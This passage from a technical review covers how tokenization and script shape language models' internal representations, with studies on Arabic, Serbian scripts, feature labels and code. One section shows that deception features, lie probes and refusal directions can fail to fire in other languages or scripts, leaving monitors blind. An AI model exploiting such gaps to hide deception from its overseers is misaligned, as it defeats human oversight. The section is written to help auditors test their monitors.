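Harrasse and colleagues traced individual predictions with cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and follow features from layer to layer. In Arabic, layers 0 to 3 mostly reassembled words. The middle layers still reached the same kind of shared representation as in the other languages, with features active across several languages. Sharing peaked in layers 5 and 6, even in a model trained without English. Splitting words therefore makes Arabic reach the shared representation later but doesn't prevent it from getting there. Whether shared features follow meaning or script is a separate question.

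Arabic predictions were still worse, and Harrasse and colleagues attribute this partly to the tokenizer. They measured how strongly a word's token embeddings were linked to the group of features that leads to the right answer. The link was weaker in languages whose words were split more, with a correlation of −0.82. They don't say how many points the correlation was computed from, and the study covers only five languages. With one point per language, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

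The measure also starts from the embeddings, before any layer has combined the fragments into a word. Meaningless fragments would have weak links at that stage even if the early layers put the word together perfectly. We would expect this correlation if splitting weakens the signal, but we can't tell from it how much of the weakness remains after the fragments are combined.

Interventions show that the later layers can use a stronger signal. When the model trained on 90 percent English text was asked in Arabic for the opposite of "men", it lacked a group of features for men and women that was present in most of the other languages. Adding these features produced the right answer. In a model with the same tokenizer but only half its training text in English, the group appeared in Arabic without this intervention. The absence of the features therefore depended on the training data, not on splitting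 alone. Separating the two causes would require training models on the same text with different Arabic tokens.

### Letters that the model never receives

Fragments that are too small require extra processing in the early layers, but whole-word tokens leave out spelling. If "table" is one token, the model receives a single vector for the word, without its individual letters. To name the third letter, the model has to use an association it learned in training, just as a model with three-digit number tokens has to have learned that 347 ends in 7.

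Models learn how their tokens are spelled. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) cites several studies that found a good deal of spelling information in token embeddings. Because this information comes from training, it can be missing or wrong for a particular token. A researcher tracing how a model counts letters will find the source of the spelling information in the learned weights, not in the prompt.

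Chinese offers a way to test whether visible parts help a model. Many characters contain a semantic radical, a component that hints at the meaning. For example, 河 (river) and 油 (oil) both contain the water radical. Computers store each of these characters as three bytes, and the first two bytes are the same because the standard character code groups characters by radical. A tokenizer that splits characters into bytes may therefore give both the same first token. The match between bytes and radicals is imperfect, since 毛 (fur) shares the first byte but not the radical.

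Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 whether characters shared a radical, how similar their meanings were, and which character in a group was the odd one out. When tokens did not match radicals, the answers shifted systematically in the wrong direction. The models were also less accurate on characters with a single token than on characters split into several, even though single-token characters tend to be more common and so should be more familiar to the models. Haslett found similar errors in twelve European languages when token boundaries did not match suffixes.

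These experiments suggest that the early layers don't always replace fragments with a clean representation of the whole character. If they did, the models' answers shouldn't depend on which fragments a character shares with others. The experiments used only the models' answers, so they don't show where in the model a misleading fragment has its effect.

### The same text in unusual fragments

A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows many other splits. Researchers can feed a model one of these and see whether it reaches the same internal state.

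Yang and colleagues used the most extreme split, making every character its own token. They decoded the vectors at each layer and counted how many of the usual tokens appeared among the five best matches at any position. The table shows results on a set of school science questions, with the recovery score taken from each model's best layer.

| Model | Accuracy, usual tokens | Accuracy, characters | Usual tokens recovered |
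|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

All three models rebuild many of the usual tokens and depend on the rebuilt versions. When Yang and colleagues removed a word's direction from the vectors at its characters, accuracy dropped substantially if the removal began in the early layers and hardly at all if it began in the late ones. Blocking attention between characters of the same token in the first five layers reduced recovery of the usual tokens.

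The recovery score doesn't explain why some models lose less accuracy than others. Qwen loses the least but has the lowest score. It may represent words in a form that this decoding misses. Timing also seems to matter. Llama recovers only about a quarter of the tokens early on, and most of the rest too late to affect the answer.

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, measured the remaining difference in OLMo-2-7B. They gave the model programming problems in the usual split and in random alternatives, and compared the vectors at the end of the prompt:

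$$x_\ell = h_\ell^{\text{alternative}} - h_\ell^{\text{usual}}$$

If splitting made no difference, $x_\ell$ would be zero in every layer $\ell$. During pretraining, its average and spread both shrank in most layers, but neither reached zero. Splitting the same text differently therefore leads to similar but not identical states, even though the model was not trained on alternative splits.

In the final layer, the average difference grew during training. Jain and colleagues interpret this as renewed sensitivity to the split. But only a normalization step separates what they count as the final layer from the layer before it, so the growth may partly reflect a change of scale. The differences do reach the output, since some alternative splits led to correct programs where the usual split had failed.

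### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

Changing how a finished model's input is split shows how the model handles unfamiliar fragments, but not what it would have learned from other tokens. To study the latter, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained fourteen models in *TokSuite*. The models share an architecture with about a billion parameters outside the embeddings, multilingual data sources and initial weights, including the starting embedding for any token shared by two vocabularies. Their tokenizers come from existing models and range from ByT5's, which reads single bytes and has 259 tokens, to ones with more than 256,000 tokens.

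The models were designed to differ only in their tokenizers, but they also differ in how much text they trained on. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, which is roughly 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5's tokenizer and 471 with Gemma 2's. To check the effect of using equal token counts, Altıntaş and colleagues also trained four models on equal amounts of text.

They tested the models on about 5,000 questions, most of them altered versions of simple ones. The alterations included typing errors, Turkish typed without its special letters, and Latin letters replaced by Cyrillic ones that look the same. The models that used either ByT5's tokenizer or TokenMonster, which revises its splits by looking ahead, were considerably more robust than those with standard tokenizers. Typing errors and similar noise did more damage in the other languages than in English, and every model had trouble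 with unusual Unicode formatting and technical notation. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) reused the models and reached the conclusion in its title.

No one seems to have compared the internals of these fourteen models yet. They would suit such a comparison well, because differences in training recipe could not explain a difference in where words are assembled. Busigin and Pinter's test would need adapting, though, because the ByT5 model has no single token for any English word of two or more letters, so there is no unsplit version to compare with.

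### Finding the position that holds the meaning

Before researchers can probe or edit the meaning of a split word, they have to find the position that holds it. If "northeastern" is split into four fragments, a probe at the first would find only "n", and a probe on the last fragment's embedding, before the first layer, would find only "astern". The best first guess is the last fragment's position, a few layers into a model with RoPE and at a later layer in a model with learned positions. Averaging over all four positions would mix the representation of the whole word with those of incomplete ones.

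The guess needs checking for each word. One way is to move the vector into a new prompt, as Kaplan and colleagues did, but this failed at every layer for almost a quarter of the words they tried. The relevant unit can also be longer than a word, as with "Star Wars". Feucht and colleagues point out that a model may also recognize a unit before its last token, such as the Eiffel Tower from "The E-iff".

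If a researcher probes layer 2 for the same concept in English and Arabic and finds it only in English, the model may not have combined the Arabic word's fragments yet. Edits to a fragment can also come too late. In the RoPE models that Busigin and Pinter tested, the first fragment's vector stopped being essential to the assembled word after layer 1 or 2, so changing it in layer 10 would probably leave the word's meaning intact.

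## Do internal features follow meaning or script?

Even after a model combines a word's fragments, its internal vectors may still depend on the letters used to spell it. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, so the word for "water" can be *voda* or вода. The two spellings share no tokens. If the same features respond to both, researchers who find them in one script can look for them in the other. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether features carry over between scripts in this way.

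Both measure agreement with the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of different items in the two sets together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose *voda* activates features 3, 8, 12 and 20, and вода activates features 3, 8, 12 and 41. The two sets share three of the five distinct features between them, so their overlap is 3/5 = 0.6. Overlap ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Two sets of equal size that share half their members have an overlap of only 0.33.

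### Hindi in Latin letters and Serbian in Cyrillic

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, used software to convert text in Hindi, Russian, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters. They then looked for language-associated units, which are neurons or SAE features that respond mainly to one language or a few. For each unit, they measured how often it was active in each language, rescaled these rates to add up to 1, and computed the entropy

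$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share for language $k$. A unit that responds only to Hindi has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to every language has the highest possible value. Verma and colleagues kept the units with low entropy, and selected them separately for native and romanized text.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the two selections was mostly below 0.3. Romanized text did not activate the units for English either, as that overlap was close to zero. Even removing the accent marks from romanized Hindi changed most of the units. Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect, and overlaps were often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. Verma and colleagues conclude that these units mainly encode the surface form of a text.

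*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The study tested five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, on 30 Serbian sentences in both scripts, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Karne passed the vector at the final token through an SAE and counted every active feature. The same sentence in the two scripts had an average feature overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. For feature sets of equal size, those overlaps correspond to sharing about 73 and 44 percent of features.

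On average, changing the script altered the features slightly less than rewording a sentence within one script, which gave an overlap of 0.54. In the smallest model, however, changing the script altered them more, with an overlap of 0.50 across scripts and about 0.61 across wordings. Even unrelated sentences had an overlap of 0.42 in that model. In the largest model, the overlap was 0.65 across scripts, about 0.50 across wordings and 0.21 for unrelated sentences. The features therefore depend much less on script as models grow.

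### Why both results can be true

The two studies count different units. Verma and colleagues exclude any unit that responds to the same meaning in many languages, because such a unit has high entropy. Their rule for SAE features is stricter and requires a feature to be active in at least 98 percent of the examples in at least one language. A feature for rivers or elections could never qualify, since most sentences mention neither. The features that remain mostly indicate which language a text is in. Karne's count includes such features along with all the features for content, grammar and punctuation.

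Suppose a sentence activates 22 features, which is about the average that Karne later measured in one layer of Gemma 3 27B. Three of them mark Serbian in Latin script, and three others replace them when the sentence is in Cyrillic. The two versions share 19 of 25 distinct features, an overlap of 0.76, while the overlap of the markers alone is 0, so the same sentence could produce both results.

The studies also differ in how familiar the text is to the models. Karne argues that romanized text is rare in training data, so romanizing a sentence makes it less natural as well as changing its script. Serbian avoids this problem because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic. Verma and colleagues anticipated a similar objection and tested how well models translate romanized text into English. Gemma 2 9B's translations scored 0.72 for similarity to a reference translation when the Russian was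 romanized and 0.76 when it was in Cyrillic, so the model can evidently interpret both. But for Korean, the scores were 0.20 for romanized text and 0.71 for the original script.

Unfamiliarity with romanized text is therefore a poor explanation for Russian but a plausible one for Korean. The average overlap rose from about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B to about 0.25 in Llama-3-8B, which translates romanized text better. This is consistent with familiarity mattering, although the larger model differs in other ways too.

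The difference in selection is probably enough to explain why the two results differ, and familiarity may widen the gap. But the studies also used different models, SAEs and token positions, and nobody seems to have applied either study's method to the other's texts. A direct test would select language-associated units from Serbian in both scripts. If their overlap is also low, selection explains most of the conflict, but if it is high, familiarity matters more. Verma and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their broader claim that models process different scripts in separate subspaces, because their selection leaves out the units most likely to be shared.

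Their interventions fit the idea that many of the selected units are language markers. When they replaced the values of units that responded only to Hindi in its native script with the averages for English text, Llama-3.2-1B often stopped writing Hindi and continued in English. The same replacement in units shared by native and romanized Hindi raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 5 percent. In Gemma 2 2B, though, replacing the shared units more than doubled perplexity, so the roles of these units differ between models.

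### Shared middle layers and late language features

Harrasse and colleagues also used entropy to measure how multilingual the features in their five-language models are. They averaged it over all the features in each layer, including both language markers and features that many languages share. Average entropy was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. This pattern appeared whether English made up 20 or 90 percent of the training text, and also in Llama-3.2-1B, but not in models with only four layers. Because the five languages include Arabic and Chinese, features that respond to all of them cannot depend on one script.

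In the last layers, a few features were active on 50 to 100 percent of the tokens in a single language. When Harrasse and colleagues switched off these features for one language and added those for another, the correct word in the new language rose sharply in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, though moving it to first place usually took further changes. These late features resemble the units that Verma and colleagues selected. But Harrasse and colleagues did not compare one language in two scripts, so a feature that seems to mark the Arabic language might instead mark Arabic letters.

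*The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) separated language from script by using Hindi and Arabic, which many people also write in Latin letters. In the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes could tell the two scripts of a language apart almost perfectly. The researchers then took the difference between the two scripts' average vectors at each layer and added a multiple of it to the residual stream. At moderate strength, this usually switched the script of the model's answer and largely preserved its meaning.

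Gurgurov and colleagues switched Hindi output from Latin letters to Devanagari, its native script, by copying the activations of five attention heads from a Devanagari run at every step. This worked every time. They found no comparably small group of heads for Latin script, and suggest that Latin is a kind of default. Consistent with this, when Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, its intermediate layers favored the Latin fragments "ka", "adu" and "va" before the last layers produced the Devanagari letters.

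### Script, wording and language compared

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) repeated the Serbian comparison on a larger scale and added other kinds of change. The study took 300 sentences with professional translations into Russian and Serbian, and converted the Serbian from Cyrillic to Latin script letter by letter. It also paired each sentence with a paraphrase, which native speakers checked, and with an unrelated sentence of similar length. The table gives the average overlap across all layers of Gemma 3 27B. The last column converts that overlap into a number of shared features, assuming each text activates 22.

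| What changes | Texts compared | Overlap | Shared features out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 | about 19 |
| Wording | English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 | about 17 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | about 15 |
| Script, wording and language | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | about 12 |
| All of these and meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | about 5 |

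Changing the script had the smallest effect. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase differed in script, language and wording, but still had three times the overlap of an unrelated pair. Their overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, which agrees with Harrasse and colleagues' finding of shared middle layers. But Serbian and Russian are closely related, so a more distant pair of languages would probably share less than 0.50.

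The amount of overlap depends on the model and the SAE. In Llama-3.1-8B, with a different family of SAEs, the overlap across scripts was 0.48 instead of 0.73, but changing the script still had the smallest effect. Overlaps are therefore best compared within one setup, which is another reason not to compare Verma and colleagues' 0.3 directly with Karne's 0.58.

Tokenization changes with script. Gemma's tokenizer splits Serbian into an average of 2.26 tokens per word in Cyrillic and 1.98 in Latin. Karne checked whether sentences with a larger difference in token count had lower overlap across scripts. The relationship explained only about 3 percent of the variation, so Karne rules out tokenization as a driver of the results. The test supports a narrower conclusion, because it compares only token counts, and the tokens for the words differ in every pair even when the counts match.

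It also matters where in the sentence the features are measured. Sentences like these normally end in a full stop, so the final token is usually the same in both scripts. It is a reasonable place to look for meaning because attention can gather information there from the whole sentence. Features at individual words may depend more on script, but Karne reports no word-level overlaps in either study.

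### Feature labels in another language

An SAE produces far more features than researchers can inspect by hand, so they usually have a language model label them. The labeling model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description, such as "Olympic athletes". Neuronpedia, an online directory, publishes many of these labels. Such a label implies that the feature responds to its subject in any language.

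Karne tested this at four layers of Gemma 3 27B. The test included only features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of the same sentence. Because the two texts differ in script, language and wording, a feature that is active on both probably follows their meaning. A language model then discarded features whose labels described form, such as a script or a type of formatting. For each remaining feature-sentence pair, Karne checked whether the feature was also active on other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often it was inactive.

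| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53 of the 27B model, the average miss rate for Serbian was 30.1 percent, four times the rate for the English paraphrase and twice the rate for Russian. Features were inactive on matching sentences 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin script, although the words were the same. At layer 16, the miss rates for the two scripts were nearly the same. The gap between Serbian and English was wider in the smaller Gemma 3 1B, where the miss rates at the last layer tested were 53.8 percent and 5.9 percent. The 27B model's features still helped distinguish matching from unrelated sentences in Serbian. At layer 53, they were inactive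 on about 95 percent of unrelated sentences, compared with 35 percent of matching sentences in Cyrillic.

Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text that are most common in training. English accounts for 40 to 45 percent of web pages, Russian for 6 to 7 percent and Serbian for less than 0.3 percent, and about 70 percent of Serbian use is in Latin script. Miss rates rise as the text becomes rarer, but four kinds of text are too few to establish the cause. Cyrillic Serbian also has more tokens per word than Latin Serbian, which could contribute to its higher miss rate. However, the gap between the scripts is largest in the late layers, and it should already be large in the early layers if the main cause were trouble assembling words from tokens.

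Karne describes the absolute differences between languages as upper bounds because of how the features were selected. Every feature had already responded to the English original and the Russian paraphrase, so it was likely to respond to the English paraphrase and the Russian original, which are rewordings of those texts. The selection didn't use Serbian, so a feature that works equally well in all three languages could still appear weaker in Serbian. The comparison between Serbian in Latin script and Serbian in Cyrillic doesn't have this problem, because the selection used neither.

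A miss also means only that the feature was inactive at the final token. A feature for athletes might have been active earlier in the sentence, at the word for "skier", and Karne would still count a miss. Karne also notes that a more general feature may respond in place of the missing one.

Some of the misses come from faulty labels. Karne examined 60 misses by hand and found that 92 percent of the labels at least partly described the feature's strongest examples. But the labeled concept was present, even partly, in only 58 percent of the sentences that the feature had missed in the Serbian test. In the other cases, the feature had responded to the English and Russian versions of a sentence that was not about its labeled subject, so the label was incomplete even for English. For example, a feature labeled "news and politics" had responded to a sentence about suspected bird flu cases.

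### Relying on a feature labeled "deception"

Karne illustrates the danger with a feature labeled "deception" but did not test one. An auditor might find such a feature in a directory and use it to monitor a model. If the label is based mostly on English examples, the feature may respond less to the same deception in Russian, and less still in Serbian Cyrillic. The auditor could not tell this from the label, and would treat the feature's inactivity as evidence of honesty when it might be due only to the script.

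The upper-bound argument offers an auditor little reassurance because it applies only to the gap between languages among features that had already responded in both English and Russian. An auditor who chooses a feature by its label has no guarantee that it responds in both, and some features with convincing English labels may hardly respond to other languages.

Evidence about deception itself is limited. *Rift* (2026) reports that a linear probe trained on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUC of 1.0, meaning that within each language it scored every lie above every honest answer. This is encouraging, but the test used one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, simple facts about capital cities and four widely used languages. A perfect ranking also doesn't guarantee that an alarm threshold chosen in English will work in other languages. If all scores are lower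 in Russian, every lie could score above every honest answer and still fall below the threshold. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes for different types of deception only in English and leaves transfer to other languages as an open question.

Results for less common languages are more worrying. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, examined how models represent harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They subtracted the average vector for safe English prompts from the average for harmful ones, which gives a direction that earlier research links to refusal. They calculated the same difference in each other language and measured how much of the English direction it contained:

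$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}}^{\top}\, r_{\text{other}}}{r_{\text{en}}^{\top}\, r_{\text{en}}}$$

A share of 1 means the other language reproduces the full English difference along this direction, and 0 means it reproduces none. At layer 16 of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share was below 0.1 in eleven of twelve model-language combinations. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 0.27. For literal translations, the share was negative in six combinations. Oppong and colleagues analyzed internal vectors, not the models' answers, so the results don't show how often the models would comply with a harmful request. The models may also have understood some of these languages poorly. Either way, a monitor that uses only the English direction would detect little in most of these cases.

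Before relying on a feature, an auditor can test it on matched honest and deceptive texts in every language and script that the model's users write in. The auditor should test all token positions and set the alarm threshold separately for each language. For Serbian, the auditor could instead convert Cyrillic text to Latin before checking it, which Karne's results suggest would reduce misses in the later layers. But this means examining a different run of the model, and its active features may differ from those in the run on the original Cyrillic text.

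## What must a model reconstruct when it reads code?

Programming languages have tokens of their own. Before a computer runs a program, other software cuts the text into names, operators, brackets and values by the rules of a grammar. A language model's tokenizer ignores the grammar and follows the statistics of its training sample. Take this line of Python, in which each dot marks a space:

`····return·math.factorial(int(x["n"]))`

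Python's grammar finds an indentation and 13 tokens. A language model's tokenizer might produce these ten instead:

`···` `·return` `·math` `.factor` `ial` `(int` `(x` `["` `n` `"]))`

The `return` token includes one space of the indentation. The token `.factor` joins an operator to part of a name, a split that *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) reports from a real model. The last token ends a string and closes three brackets.

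A model reading this line has to put `factorial` back together, as it does with split words in ordinary text. It may also need facts that no single token contains, such as where the string ends, how many brackets are open after `n`, and which earlier line gave `x` its value.

### Closing a string

The most complete accounts of how a model does this come from unusually simple networks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes transformers trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. For each of 20 small tasks, the researchers searched for a circuit, the smallest set of internal values that still performs the task when every other value is fixed at its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted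 code equally well.

In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, so `("hello` needs `")` and `('hello` needs `')`. The circuit that does this has only nine connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to both `("` and `('`, which marks where the string opens. Another is positive for `("` and negative for `('`, which records the type of quotation mark. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening token and copies the second neuron's signal to the current position, where its sign determines which closing mark gets the higher score.

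Gao and colleagues also tested this on an ordinary four-layer model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, and trained maps between the two models' vectors. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model from double to single and used the maps to apply the same change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The quote type therefore meets both parts of the standard for a readable computation.

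The tokenizer probably made this circuit simpler. Gao and colleagues trained a BPE tokenizer with 2,048 tokens on their own data, and chose `("` and `('` for the task because each always forms its own token, while a bare quotation mark can end up in many different tokens. One embedding therefore contains both the opening of a string and the type of mark. They did not compare tokenizers, so how much this helped is unknown. Most of their models had no positional encoding. In some earlier models, learned absolute positions in separate channels made activity within the attention heads sparser, which they count as a gain in interpretability.

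A bare quotation mark is ambiguous because the same character opens and closes a string. This matters in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a study that tries to describe single weights. For each weight, a language model wrote short rules for where in a text the weight matters, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". To score a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere, which raised the model's loss by some amount $\Delta$. They then restored it only where the rule holds and measured how much of the rise remained:

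$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{remaining rise}}{\Delta}$$

The "inverse" is the same quantity with the weight restored only where the rule does not hold. The score is

$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\ 1 - \text{inverse})$$

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the rule holds leaves a rise of 0.002, recovery is 0.8. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't hold leaves a rise of 0.009, inverse recovery is 0.1. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and holds at no more than half of all positions. This limit excludes rules that score well because they are nearly always true.

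One weight in the string-closing circuit makes a closing quotation mark less likely while a string is still open. The best rule that used only the current token had a recovery score of −0.98, which means that restoring the weight where the rule holds leaves the loss almost twice as far above normal as removing the weight altogether. The best rule that could also check up to eight earlier tokens scored +0.83. A rule that held almost nowhere would score about 0, so the −0.98 partly reflects a bad guess by the language model that wrote the rules. But a score of 0 would still be far short of 0.75.

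These rules are about tokens, so the tokenizer affects which weights have a short description. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, and some of its input weights respond separately to tokens of one, two or three digits. With single-digit tokenization, every number token would have one digit, so the weights could not make this distinction.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero weights from this model and found that 15 percent were reliably interpretable on repeated samples of new text, compared with 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model. The rules predict when a weight matters but not what it computes.

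### Counting open brackets

Another of Gao and colleagues' circuits decides whether to close a list with `]` or a nested list with `]]`. An attention head gives all earlier tokens about the same weight and passes on a signal that comes only from opening brackets. If each bracket contributes 1, the output after $n$ tokens with $b$ opening brackets is

$$\text{depth signal} = \frac{b}{n}$$

A later head compares this signal with a threshold and favors `]]` when the signal is higher. Two brackets among 20 tokens give a signal of 0.1, and one gives 0.05. But two brackets among 40 tokens also give 0.05, so the model should confuse a long nested list with a short flat one.

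The complete model, not just the extracted circuit, wrongly wrote `]` at the end of long nested lists. It also wrote `]]` after a flat list when an earlier comment contained unmatched opening brackets. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

Such tests on the complete model matter because the search for circuits can mislead. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, applied a similar search to English sentences and found a circuit for a nonsense task, writing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 internal values were enough for over 95 percent accuracy. In other circuits, some values played a different role than in the complete model. Drori set the removed values to zero and suggests that using their averages instead might have given more faithful circuits. These problems are less of a concern for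 the bracket circuit because it correctly predicted new errors of the complete model.

An average can't record which types of bracket are open or in what order. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports that some components of a much larger model maintain a stack, which stores the type of each open bracket by nesting level. Removing the 24 dimensions that hold the stack reduced accuracy on the closing bracket from 61.4 to 14.8 percent, while removing random sets of 24 dimensions left it at 58.4 to 62.6 percent. The model clearly depends on these dimensions, but a stronger test would change one stored bracket from round to square and check whether the model closes it with `]`.

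The way a tokenizer groups closing brackets determines how much of the count a model needs at once. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied seven models whose tokenizers have a separate token for each run of one to four closing parentheses. After `print(str(str(str(123`, the model has to choose `))))` in a single step, just as a model with three-digit tokenization has to write 578. All seven models were always right when the answer was one or two parentheses, but the four GPT-2 models never got four right. A model could write four single parentheses instead, but Rai and colleagues found that models rarely succeed when they depart from the tokenizer's grouping.

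The models sometimes made errors even when the count was present. In CodeLlama-7B, one attention head favored the right token almost every time, while the complete model was right 96 percent of the time. Other components added noise. For example, one neuron raised the scores of both `)))` and `))))`. Amplifying the most reliable components raised some models' accuracy from 0 to around 100 percent.

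### Measuring a line in characters

Many programs and documents limit the length of a line. A model that continues such a text has to predict where the line breaks, but tokens vary in length and carry no character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", and the space before it would take the line to 51, so the model should start a new line. The word "tin" would still fit.

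When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's vectors for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a winding curve in about six dimensions. A linear probe still predicted the count well, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, on which the model could keep 150 counts distinct only with vectors of very different lengths, and a separate direction for each count, which would take 150 dimensions.

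The model also uses the curve to compare the current character count with the line width. It stores the width of earlier lines on a similar curve, and certain attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Their attention to the previous line break is therefore strongest when the line is nearly full. Several heads use different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the characters left. Near the end of the network, this estimate and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

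To test the account, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count at the end of the "aluminum" text with the average for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether the model predicted a line break. Deleting those dimensions had a large effect only where a line break came next. The character count is therefore readable in this report's sense, even though it isn't written in any token.

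The researchers first tried to find it with probes and patching alone. They made little progress, partly because they were probing for a mixture of the current count and the line width. They then learned from the features of a relative of the sparse autoencoder that the model represents the two separately.

Symbols from code can also make the mechanism fail. Some of the counting heads attend to `@@`, which marks positions in files that record changes to a program. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted `@@` into the "aluminum" text without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the prediction changed. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried left the line break as the top prediction, and the few that badly disrupted that prediction were mostly symbols from code.

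Much of this mechanism exists because tokens differ in length. The early heads estimate the character count by multiplying the number of tokens since the last line break by about four, and then correct for long and short tokens. If every character were a token, the number of tokens would equal the character count.

### Changing the spacing or the names

Changing the spacing or naming style of a program can change its tokens without changing what the program does. Li and colleagues wrote 24 rules for such edits. Six change the style of names, for example from `sortedLst` to `sorted_lst`, and 18 add spaces, for example between the brackets in `()`. Nine models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters fixed, summarized or translated the edited programs. On average, the naming edits switched the result from right to wrong or from wrong to right in 9.3 percent of the programs they altered, and the spacing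 edits did so in 8.3 percent.

Average accuracy changed much less, by −2.9 to +0.3 points depending on the rule, because gains and losses partly cancelled out. This may be why *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (2025) found that removing indentation, spaces and line breaks had little effect on average performance.

Li and colleagues attribute the changes to tokenization. They compared programs in which the edit changed how at least one name was split with programs in which every name was split as before. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the result switched.

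| Model | Naming edits, same splits | Naming edits, new splits | Spacing edits, same splits | Spacing edits, new splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 8.1 | 11.2 | 7.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.6 | 10.6 | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 6.6 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 7.1 |

New splits were associated with more switches in every case, but most of the effect was present without new splits. Programs with new splits may also contain more names, and so more edits. A model may also do worse on `()` written with a space simply because that form is rare. In Java code on GitHub, Li and colleagues counted `()` 144 million times and the spaced version only 195,000 times.

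Names also affect models through their meaning. *When Names Disappear* (2025) tests models on code with misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code. Poor splitting is unlikely to explain this, because a tokenizer can split a misleading name as cleanly as an accurate one.

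These results all concern behavior. Li and colleagues also compared the vectors inside Qwen2.5-Coder 32B before and after each edit. The vectors had almost nothing in common at the input, became more alike in the middle layers and diverged again at the output. For two of the edits that added spaces, they stayed different even in the middle layers. The overall pattern fits the idea that early layers remove most differences in tokenization, but the researchers did not alter the vectors, so they can't tell whether the remaining differences caused the changed answers.

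No study seems to have compared the mechanisms of code models that differ only in their tokenizer. Meister's models come close to differing only in this way. They share a 24-layer design and were trained on the same documents in the same order with 85 tokenizers, but vocabulary size also changes the number of parameters. We can learn little about these models from scores alone. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) report in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that scores on four tests, two of them in programming, varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much across tokenizers as they would across repeated runs.

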